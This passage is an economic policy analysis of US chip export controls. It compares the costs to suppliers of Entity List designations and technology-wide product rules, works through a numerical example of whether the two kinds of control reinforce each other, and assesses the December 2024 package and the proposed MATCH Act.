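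The result for companies that left also offers limited reassurance. Its confidence interval includes a loss of 3.2 points, which Bai and Li call modest but which is more than half of the average return. The study counts a company as leaving only if it still supplied Huawei for part of the period after 2020, so none of the three groups includes suppliers that stopped for good when BIS listed Huawei in May 2019. The study also omits companies that left in 2020, for lack of data. The suppliers that the controls forced out first may have lost the most.

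### Why share prices and accounts seem to disagree

Crosignani and colleagues find a clear fall in share prices and profits. Bai and Li find no average change in profitability, but the two sets of results are compatible.

Bai and Li's average is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 2.5 points, and the 1.6-point fall in operating profit estimated in the New York Fed paper lies well inside it. The two papers measure profit slightly differently, but a sample of 39 suppliers could not reliably detect a loss of that size.

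A fall in a share price can also reflect a change in profits that is too small to see in the accounts. If a listing permanently reduces a company's profits by 2.5%, its shares should fall by about 2.5%. But if the company had a 6% return on assets, that return would fall only 0.15 percentage points, to 5.85%. Bai and Li's margin of error is more than 15 times as large.

In the New York Fed paper, suppliers' operating profit fell by a quarter of its average, while their share prices fell by only 2.5%. Investors may have expected the loss to be temporary. If a company's shares are worth 20 times its annual profit, one year's profit is 5% of its value. Losing a quarter of that profit for two years would reduce the value by 2.5%, and for three years by 3.75%. Both figures are within the uncertainty around the share-price estimate, so the profit and share-price results are consistent if most suppliers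 recovered within about three years.

Bai and Li date the restrictions from 2020, because BIS had issued temporary licences that allowed much of the trade with Huawei to continue. Their baseline year is 2019, so any profit that suppliers lost between May and December of that year lowers the baseline and makes the measured damage smaller. Investors had already reacted in May. Huawei was an unusually attractive customer, with billions of dollars in licensed purchases after its listing, and suppliers to smaller listed firms may have had less reason to keep supplying them.

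Data covering only a few years can also miss later losses. Qualcomm, an American chip designer, continued to sell phone chips to Huawei under licence. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* reports that Qualcomm could lose more than $10 billion in revenue in 2024, after Huawei switched to processors made by SMIC. If that estimate is right, the loss came five years after the listing, beyond the three years that Crosignani and colleagues follow and after Bai and Li's data end.

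### The October 2022 announcement in the stock market

No academic event study of the October 2022 rules appears to exist. *Collateral Damage* reports that the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, fell 8% after the announcement and 3% after the October 2023 revision, but later recovered.

The 8% fall is not comparable with the 2.5% for listings because it has not been adjusted for the movement of the rest of the market. Suppose chip shares usually move 1.5% for every 1% in the market, and the market fell by 3% over the same days. The index would then have fallen by 4.5% without any new rules, and the controls could account for only the remaining 3.5 points. Carpenter (2022), in *Chip companies are already slumping*, also reported that the industry was already in trouble when the rules arrived, so bad news about ordinary demand could have reached investors in the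 same days.

The effect was probably larger than the index shows. Investors already knew part of the news from the August licence requirement for Nvidia's best chips and from Sullivan's September preview. The index also averages companies that sold the restricted products with others that did not. The Vibes' *Asian chipmakers plunge after US unveils China export controls* (2022) described a sell-off that spread to chip companies in Asia, which makes it even harder to find an unaffected comparison group.

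*Collateral Damage* also wrongly attributes the 2.5% fall and the $130 billion loss to the October 2022 announcement. Crosignani and colleagues estimated both figures from 250 listings between 2010 and 2022 in which BIS added a supplier's customer to one of its lists. They did not estimate the effect of the October chip controls.

The CSIS study also compares the two kinds of control, but it measures research spending at the 30 chip companies in the index, not suppliers' losses. CSIS grouped the companies by whether their managers had told investors that a control affected them. In the two years after the Huawei listing, affected and unaffected companies both spent about 30% more on research than in the two years before. After October 2022, spending rose by 68% at affected companies and 27% at the others. AI demand favoured the sellers of restricted chips, so the comparison cannot show that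 product rules did them no harm. It does show that any harm was small compared with the growth in demand elsewhere.

### What chip and equipment companies reported

Companies have to warn investors about large expected losses, and these warnings give a more direct measure of what suppliers lost under product rules. The three largest American toolmakers all issued warnings in the weeks after the October 2022 rules. Lam Research expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023, and Applied Materials up to $2.5 billion in its 2023 financial year. KLA, which makes inspection equipment, expected to lose $600 million to $900 million. Together, the three companies expected to lose between $5 billion and $6 billion.

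The measured fall was much smaller. *Collateral Damage* cites figures from the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, showing that American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.4 billion in 2022 to $5.9 billion in 2023. Customs data leave out the machines that American companies build in Asia, but the companies' accounts also show a short dip. Lam's revenue from China fell from about $5.3 billion in the year to June 2022 to $4.5 billion the next year, then rose to $6.3 billion the year after. Chinese fabs were buying permitted older tools in bulk, perhaps stockpiling some of them.

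The warnings could still have been accurate. A company that expected to sell $7 billion, lost $2 billion to the rules and gained $1.5 billion from unexpected orders for older tools would report $6.5 billion, only $0.5 billion less than expected. Some of those extra orders might have come only because of the rules and should then be subtracted from the loss, but company accounts do not separate them from the other extra orders.

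Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong grew from about $6 billion in the year ending January 2023 to $17 billion in the year ending January 2025, while China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13%. The company evidently lost sales it would otherwise have made, but these figures do not show how many.

The exception is Nvidia's H20 chip, because one rule affected one product on a known date and the company counted the orders it could not fill. Nvidia had redesigned the chip to stay under the limits, but the government imposed a licence requirement on it in April 2025. Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion and eventually recorded $4.5 billion for unsold chips and supplies it had promised to buy. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier that quarter, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter.

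Unlike controls that name a buyer, product rules can also stop a product's sales worldwide, not just in China. According to Lawfare, the US government placed export controls on the leading models of Anthropic, an American AI company, in June 2026 and withdrew them less than three weeks later. The order covered every non-American, including those in the United States, so Anthropic in effect had to shut the models off worldwide.

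### Loss per dollar of sales stopped

Dividing a supplier's loss by the value of the sales a control stops would make entity listings and technology-wide rules comparable. The loss depends on whether the control takes effect before the goods are made and whether they have another buyer. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $40 to make. If a control stops the sale before production starts, the supplier loses its $60 margin. If the chip is already made and has no other buyer, the supplier loses the full $100. If another customer will pay $90 for it, the supplier loses $10.

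The H20 is close to the second case, because Nvidia designed it for China and customers elsewhere could buy faster chips. The $4.5 billion charge equals 43 cents for each dollar of the $10.5 billion in sales that Nvidia could not make or did not expect to make over the two quarters. Nvidia also lost the profit it would have earned on those sales, so its full loss was probably well above 50 cents per dollar, before counting any later sales under licence.

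A listing should cost suppliers less than a product rule per dollar of blocked sales, because they can still offer the same goods to other Chinese buyers. But affected suppliers dropped some unlisted customers, signed up fewer new ones and did not find replacements in the United States or allied countries within three years. If suppliers cannot or will not redirect their sales, a listing costs them nearly as much per dollar as a product rule.

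The existing data do not allow the same calculation for listings. FactSet records that two companies trade but not how much they sell each other, so the sales that a listing stopped are unknown. The estimated 8% fall in revenue would be about $115 million a year for an affected supplier of median size, with revenue of $1.4 billion. That figure includes lost sales to the listed customer, lost sales to unlisted Chinese buyers and any unrelated losses. The $857 million average loss in market value can't be meaningfully divided by the $115 million, because the average reflects much larger companies and covers expected profits for many years ahead.

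For equipment, customs data give some idea of the sales that the October 2022 rules stopped. Hayakawa estimates that American equipment exports to China fell by 63% relative to other trade. But the toolmakers' China revenue soon recovered, so there is no clear loss to divide by the lost sales. A ratio based on the toolmakers' early warnings would reflect what managers feared in the first weeks, and one based on their later accounts would be close to zero.

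BIS has some of the missing data on lost sales. Each licence application states the value of the goods, so the refused applications would show the value of the sales blocked under both kinds of control. They would not cover sales that companies gave up without applying, including all sales to unlisted customers that suppliers decided to avoid.

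## Whether listings and technology-wide rules reinforce each other

Every large set of US chip controls since October 2022 has combined rules on products with restrictions on named buyers, so suppliers usually bear the cost of both. People who say that the two "reinforce" each other may mean only that each adds something when the other is already in force. A stronger claim is that the two together deny more than the sum of what each would deny alone. Economists call two measures complements in the strict sense only if the stronger claim holds. The test is a subtraction:

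interaction = denied by both together − denied by listings alone − denied by the product rule alone

If the result is positive, the controls are strict complements, and adopting one makes the other more valuable. If it is negative, they partly substitute for each other, and each adds less value when the other is already in place.

### An example with 100 tools

Suppose Chinese firms want 100 tools for uses that concern the US government, and listed firms want 60 of them. A product rule covers tools above a technical threshold, which make up 80% of the tools wanted by listed firms and 80% of those wanted by unlisted firms. Foreign toolmakers replace 30% of the tools that a control blocks. Listed firms also get a quarter of their blocked tools through unlisted affiliates, except for tools covered by the product rule, which applies to the affiliates too.

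Listings alone block 60 tools. Affiliates buy 15 of these and foreign makers replace 30% of the other 45, so the listings deny 31.5. The product rule alone blocks 80 tools and denies 56.

| Buyer and tool | Tools wanted | Denied by listings alone | Denied by product rule alone | Denied by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed, above threshold | 48 | 25.2 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Listed, below threshold | 12 | 6.3 | 0 | 6.3 |
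| Unlisted, above threshold | 32 | 0 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Unlisted, below threshold | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 31.5 | 56 | 62.3 |

Together, the two controls deny 62.3 tools, more than either denies alone. But their separate effects sum to 87.5, so the interaction is −25.2 and the controls are not strict complements. The shortfall equals the number of tools that the listings would have denied among the 48 that both controls cover. Listings alone deny 31.5 tools, but they add only 6.3 once the product rule is in place.

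An extra 6.3 tools may still justify the listings, because listings don't interrupt trade with unlisted firms. A lower technology-wide threshold that covered the same tools would also stop harmless sales.

### Assumptions that would change the result

Controls cannot deny more than 100% of the tools they cover. In the example, the listings alone deny 52.5% of the tools in the first row of the table and the product rule alone denies 70%. These sum to more than 100%, so the two controls together cannot deny more than the sum of their separate effects. Strict complementarity requires controls that leak badly when used separately and much less when used together.

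More leakage through affiliates would not make the interaction positive. If listed firms got every blocked tool through affiliates, listings alone would deny nothing and both controls together would deny 56, the same as the product rule alone, so the interaction would rise only to zero. The usual argument for combining the controls, that a product rule closes the affiliate loophole, therefore supports only the weaker claim.

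Foreign supply could reverse the result. Suppose foreign makers replace 60% of blocked tools when only one control is in force but 30% when both are, because allied governments cooperate only if they have both a list of restricted goods and the names of the buyers. Listings alone then deny 18 tools and the product rule alone denies 32, for a sum of 50, while the two together deny 62.3. If replacement under both controls stays at 30%, the controls become strict complements once foreign makers replace slightly more than half of the blocked tools under either control alone.

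False statements by buyers could also reverse this result. Suppose that fabs evade an end-use rule for 80% of the tools it covers by falsely claiming to make only older chips, but that a listed firm cannot do this itself or through an affiliate. The rule alone denies 11.2 tools, and the two controls together deny 44.4, slightly more than the 42.7 total of their separate effects. These assumptions are generous, since an unlisted affiliate could make the same false claim, and the reversal requires such claims to succeed more than three-quarters of the time.

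Controls can also be strict complements when they close different routes to the same end. A company that needs 100 AI chips and can either buy or make all of them still gets all 100 if the United States closes only one route, but gets none if it closes both.

### Huawei's listing and foreign-made chips

The 2020 extension of Huawei's listing looks like the clearest example of reinforcement. Huawei's revenue kept growing after BIS listed it in 2019 and fell sharply only after the extension. Some trade data from Japan and Korea also suggest an effect, though the Korean estimates conflict.

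The strict test is not meaningful for the extension, however, because the extension applies only to companies whose entries carry the relevant footnote. Without the listing, it would have denied Huawei nothing, so any extra effect automatically makes the combination greater than the sum of its parts. The episode is better evidence that a listing without jurisdiction over foreign goods loses much of its effect when foreign factories can supply the buyer.

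Mariani, in *Export Controls Beyond Security* (2026), dates the shift from restricting firms to denying a whole industry to October 2022, not 2020. Testing whether that later step reinforced Huawei's listing would require estimating what the country-wide chip rule would have done to Huawei had BIS never listed it. Huawei had already lost access to advanced foreign chips when the rule arrived, so its records contain no period in which it faced the rule without being listed.

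The Sophgo orders show that two controls may not fail independently. TSMC apparently did not know who was behind its customer or what the processor was for, and the same false account could defeat both the listing and the chip rule. If each control stops 80% of attempts and their failures are unrelated, only 4% of attempts get past both. If every attempt that gets past one control also gets past the other, 20% get past both, the same share as with one control alone.

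### The December 2024 package

The package BIS announced on 2 December 2024 is the most deliberate attempt to combine listings with technology-wide rules. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes new country-wide rules on memory and equipment, a longer list of tools restricted only for certain buyers, and 140 additions to the Entity List.

The memory rule covers high-bandwidth memory, which BIS measures by bandwidth density, in gigabytes per second per square millimetre. CSIS puts the threshold for the country-wide ban at 3.3. A 100-square-millimetre stack that moves 300 gigabytes a second has a density of 3.0 and can still go to China under strict conditions, including that it is sold directly to a user that will not put it in AI chips. If the same stack moved 400 gigabytes a second, its density would be 4.0, and officials would normally refuse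 a licence.

Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory in volume, and Huawei was getting it mainly from Samsung, according to CSIS. That was four years after BIS had extended Huawei's listing to foreign-made chips, so either the purchases went through other companies or the terms of the listing allowed them. In both cases, a rule on the memory itself could block sales that the listing had not stopped. The rule also closed part of a second route to AI computing, since a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could buy Huawei's, which depended on Korean memory. Controls on finished chips and on parts for Chinese-made ones are plausible strict complements, but both are product rules, so they do not show that naming buyers makes a product rule stronger.

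For equipment, BIS applied country-wide rules to the most advanced machines and buyer-based restrictions to a much larger group, which CSIS calls node-agnostic because fabs can use these machines for both old and new generations of chips. A country-wide ban on the larger group would hit fabs that make ordinary chips, but without any controls advanced fabs could buy the machines too. Dividing the tools this way reduces the overlap between the two controls. In the 100-tool example, BIS would use listings mainly for the 12 tools below the threshold, where their effect adds to that of the product rule. This is a sensible design, but it only moves the interaction towards zero and so falls short of strict complementarity.

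According to CSIS, most of the 140 names were Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries, to which allied companies could still sell components, so listing them mainly widened the controls' coverage. Allen's explanation, that the names help licence reviewers and allied officials apply the existing end-use rule, therefore accounts for only part of the list.

Some weaknesses lay outside both instruments. BIS exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from the new rules on foreign-made equipment, but not South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan or Israel. Chinese buyers also had plenty of warning. Reuters reported the memory plan in late July 2024, and large-scale stockpiling had begun by early August. Welch and Schneider noted that the memory ban took effect a month after it was announced.

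Even a listed company that is also under a facility rule can find a way round both. Industry sources told CSIS that YMTC's network had continued to get most American equipment through shell companies, of which XMC, a YMTC subsidiary, was arguably the most important. That fits poorly with Fuller's account of YMTC facing unusually strict licensing, unless officials were strict with YMTC itself while its subsidiary bought the tools. BIS added XMC to the Entity List in December 2024, but the same package created a licence exception that applied to XMC.

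The early sales figures are ambiguous. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, in *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), found that ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, sold less to restricted Chinese companies in the first months of 2025 than at the 2024 rate, though more than in 2022. The listings may have made the two toolmakers cautious. But Allen had predicted in December 2024 that Chinese demand would fall regardless of the controls, because buyers had already bought three to five years' worth of equipment. The new product rules and the listings also arrived on the same day, so the sales figures cannot separate any effects they had.

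### Licences for named buyers of advanced chips

Officials add company names to a product rule to make it stricter in the packages above, but since December 2025 they have also used names to loosen one. Nvidia's H200 is above the country-wide threshold, but officials can license it case by case for approved Chinese customers. According to Mariani, Trump confirmed after his May 2026 summit with Xi that he was willing to let approved companies buy it. The validated buyers in the 2007 military rule were an earlier example of this approach.

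Such licences can only reduce the number of chips a rule denies, so they cannot pass the strict test. They might improve precision, the share of blocked chips that are of concern. Suppose a rule blocks 100 chips, 60 of which are of concern, and officials then license 30. If they choose well, 27 of the 30 are harmless, and 57 of the 70 chips still blocked are of concern, which raises precision from 60% to 81%. If they can't tell the buyers apart, 18 of the 30 licensed chips are of concern, so precision stays at 60% and the rule stops 42 chips of concern instead of 60.

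Officials have not published the information needed to tell which is closer to the truth, such as the buyers' names and what they do with the chips. A licence also identifies only the company that takes delivery, and that company can rent computing time to others. The effectiveness of the check on the buyer therefore depends on the conditions on use and later inspections.

Approvals also overstate the trade, partly because Beijing has limited imports to protect domestic chipmakers. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (2026) that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to the region in the three months to October. If a licensed chip goes unsold because the Chinese government discourages the purchase, neither the entity listings nor the technology-wide rules blocked the sale.

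The AI Overwatch Act, one of three export-control bills that Congress may attach to the annual defence act, would remove some of this discretion. For at least 18 months, it would bar sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200.

### The case for country-wide equipment controls

The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that controls on chipmaking equipment work only if they apply to all of China. Its staff obtained sales data from the five largest toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The five received $38 billion in revenue from China in their 2024 financial years, 39% of their total.

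Between 2022 and 2024, the American companies' sales to already restricted buyers fell by 56%, to $786 million. ASML and Tokyo Electron's sales to such buyers more than tripled, to about $4.2 billion. The committee concludes that restrictions on named companies limit American sellers but leave foreign ones free to supply the same buyers.

The American decline is evidence that restrictions on buyers can work, but it does not isolate the effect of listing. YMTC, for example, came under both the facility rule and the Entity List in the last three months of 2022. The 56% decline therefore combines the effects of the two controls, which still need to be separated.

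The foreign increase also overstates how much foreign companies replaced American sales. American sales fell by about $1 billion, while foreign sales rose by at least $2.8 billion, so most of the rise cannot have replaced lost American sales. Some of the rise comes from how sales are counted. The figures include a buyer only once it is on a US list, so they leave out a sale to YMTC in early 2022 but include an identical sale in 2023. The committee also counts companies on the Pentagon's list and an investment blacklist, neither of which restricts exports. Much of ASML's $3 billion was presumably for lithography machines, which no American company sells.

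The committee's data on Lam Research bear more directly on whether a listing pushes sales to other Chinese buyers. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of Lam's Chinese revenue from buyers already under restriction fell from 29% to 7%. The share from buyers that were still unrestricted, but would be on one of the lists by February 2025, rose from 10% to 52%. The committee suggests that Lam redirected sales to companies that had taken over the restricted firms' role. That may be true of several Huawei-linked fabs that BIS listed in December 2024. But the group probably also includes CXMT, which joined only the Pentagon's list, in January 2025, and was already large and expanding on its own account. The committee did not publish Lam's sales to each customer, so the share that went to substitutes for the listed firms is unknown. The committee does not accuse any of the toolmakers of breaking the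 law.

ASML's sales are stronger evidence. After the Dutch government restricted its best immersion machines for the whole of China, orders for two of those models fell to zero. Orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. US rules barred that model only from selected advanced fabs, although it can make 7-nanometre chips. China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. A buyer-based restriction is easy to get around when hundreds of permitted buyers can order the same machine, because they can move it or change what their fabs make. The same figures show that buyers can also get around a country-wide rule, since they moved to the next model down.

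The committee wants to end that pattern by controlling every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the largest size in use. A toolmaker cannot easily design a useful product just below that limit, but the rule would also affect fabs making chips as old as the 90-nanometre generation.

Licensing policy further complicates the committee's argument that the entity-based approach has failed. From January 2021 to December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. Officials approved 110, refused 22, and left the rest pending or returned them without a decision. They therefore approved 83% of the applications they decided, and the rate for a second toolmaker was 89%. SMIC's progress is therefore weak evidence about what a listing with a strict licence policy would achieve.

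#### The MATCH Act

The committee does not propose to replace listings. It wants country-wide rules, more names and the same restrictions on allied sellers. The MATCH Act has the same structure. As introduced in April, the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would do two things:

- It would ban sales to the whole country of equipment that China cannot make in high volume and at comparable quality, including all immersion lithography machines.
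- It would require licences, which officials would refuse, for a much wider range of goods and for servicing at advanced fabs and at any facility linked to SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Huawei, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong or Chinese toolmakers.

Existing foreign-owned fabs in China would be exempt. A revised text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) later that month kept both parts.

According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece*, a country-wide ban makes a buyer's corporate structure irrelevant, because no shell company in China can lawfully receive the machine. This affiliate argument, which also appears in the 100-tool example, explains why a ban adds to listings and why listings add less once the ban exists.

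Servicing offers a better argument for strict complementarity. Suppose a fab has ten machines and two break down each year. If it can either repair them or buy replacements, it keeps ten. If it can do neither, it has eight after a year, so the two restrictions only have an effect together. The country-wide ban covers purchases and the facility restrictions cover repairs. American companies currently may not service advanced Chinese fabs, but Dutch and Japanese companies may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (2026).

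How well this would work depends on who can do the repairs. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's service engineers in China are mostly Chinese and could work for other employers. Replacement parts are harder to find, particularly for lithography machines, though Chinese firms and unauthorised vendors sell some of them. Congress has also weakened this part of the bill. Eastland reported that the latest version requires US permission for servicing instead of banning it, so its effect would depend on how officials decide applications.

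The bill is close to becoming law. In November, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Senate's defence bill included the measure, and that the administration had given technical feedback on it without endorsing it. In early December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put it in the final defence act, according to Eastland. Both chambers still have to pass the act.

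### The case for narrower listings

Opponents of broad equipment bans first object that toolmakers would lose revenue that pays for the research keeping them ahead. Zhang reports that China's share of ASML's sales was 29.1% in 2025 and is expected to fall to about 20% in 2026. The select committee replies that the demand would move elsewhere, quoting Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, as saying that fabs China could not build would be built in other countries. This is reasonable for machines that meet current world demand for chips, but less convincing for those that Chinese firms have bought years ahead of need, since no other buyer would have wanted them yet. The toolmakers would probably lose some revenue, but less than they earn in China.

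The broad ban would also stop much ordinary trade. According to Hindustan Times, China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and could not expand that production without new lithography machines. Whether this makes the ban imprecise depends on which purchases are considered a concern, and trade data cannot settle that. The select committee wants to restrict these chips too, because weapons use them. Someone who shares that aim will see most of the blocked sales as appropriate targets, while someone worried only about AI processors will not.

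Broad controls may also give Chinese toolmakers more customers. Bernstein estimates that their share of equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, has argued that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of rival technology. The committee disagrees, arguing that partial controls let Chinese firms replace foreign tools one at a time while learning from busy fabs, and that a comprehensive ban would make them develop everything at once for a shrinking set of customers.

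The rise in market share fits both accounts, because it happened under a mixture of listings and country-wide rules, and with heavy state support. The kind of tool probably matters more than the choice between listings and country-wide rules. Chinese etching and deposition machines are already close to what advanced production needs, according to ChinaTalk, so a ban on foreign ones could quickly lose its effect. In lithography the gap is much wider. The MATCH Act follows this distinction by covering tools that China cannot yet match, but the bill as introduced bases the comparison on what China can make at the date of enactment. A tool could therefore stay controlled after a Chinese company had learned to make an equivalent, though the act would expire after five years.

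Getting allied consent is a more immediate obstacle. Tom Berendsen, the Dutch foreign minister, said in Beijing on 25 November 2026 that his government was trying to stop the bill, Zhang reported. Under the bill, Washington would impose its own rules on allied companies if their governments did not adopt matching ones within 150 days, or up to 240 with an extension. ChinaTalk compares this with 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from working on a Soviet gas pipeline and gave up within months. It adds that the Dutch and Japanese have been negotiating over chip equipment for years and already accept US jurisdiction over some shipments from other countries.

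The deadline would itself give China time to buy more machines. At its recent rate of about 90 immersion machines a year, China would buy about 60 more in 240 days, even without stockpiling.

Allies would not necessarily find listings easier to accept. Japan and the Netherlands have adopted country-wide controls on advanced tools, but neither has barred sales of ordinary tools to all the companies on the American list. A rule that names buyers is simpler for a small licensing office to administer, but it requires an ally to treat a particular Chinese company as a threat because Washington does. The MATCH Act calls for allies to adopt both kinds of control, so their objections to it don't show which one they would resist more.

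### What data would identify an interaction

A researcher would need to follow four groups of sales, those of controlled and uncontrolled tools to listed and unlisted buyers, and compare them before and after the controls:

interaction = [loss to listed buyers − loss to unlisted buyers, for controlled tools] − [the same difference, for uncontrolled tools]

In the 100-tool example, listed and unlisted buyers both lose 70% of the controlled tools. Listed buyers also lose 52.5% of the uncontrolled tools, while unlisted buyers lose none. The interaction is the gap between listed and unlisted buyers for controlled tools (zero) minus the gap for uncontrolled tools (52.5 points), or −52.5 points. Multiplying this by the 48 tools that both controls cover gives the same −25.2 as the subtraction. The method assumes that a listing alone would deny the same share of controlled as of uncontrolled tools.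 That is true in the example, but may not be in reality if advanced tools have fewer foreign substitutes.

Most trade studies use logarithms, which test whether two effects multiply rather than add. Such a study can therefore find a positive interaction even when two controls together deny less than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that each control alone halves a firm's purchases and that both together cut them by 80%. If the controls did not interact, a logarithmic model would predict a cut of 75%, so the study would find that they reinforce each other. They do not reinforce each other by the strict test, because 80% is less than 50% plus 50%.

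The best existing data are probably the toolmakers' sales ledgers. The select committee has seen the companies' sales to individual Chinese customers but has published mostly totals. Adding each machine's control number and delivery date would give a researcher data for all four groups. The researcher would still need sales by Japanese and Dutch companies to see whether the buyer replaced the machine, and would miss any tool that moved between fabs after delivery.

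Timing is the harder problem. The December 2024 listings and product rules came on the same day. YMTC was listed two months after the October 2022 rules, too soon to separate the two effects on purchases of machines that fabs order far in advance. In November 2026 the data-centre rule took effect four days before BIS announced the Megaspeed listings. Each package also followed months of rumours, so buyers had changed their behaviour before any official date.

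The suspension of the Affiliates Rule offers a cleaner comparison. For about six weeks in late 2025, majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies faced the same restrictions as their owners, while the country-wide rules stayed largely the same. Sales of controlled and uncontrolled tools to those subsidiaries before, during and after those weeks would show what a listing adds when a product rule is already in force. However, buyers could have delayed orders for six weeks, so any drop in sales might reflect postponement more than denial. If the rule returns in January 2027 and stays, researchers will have a longer period to study, provided that Congress does not change the equipment rules at the same time.
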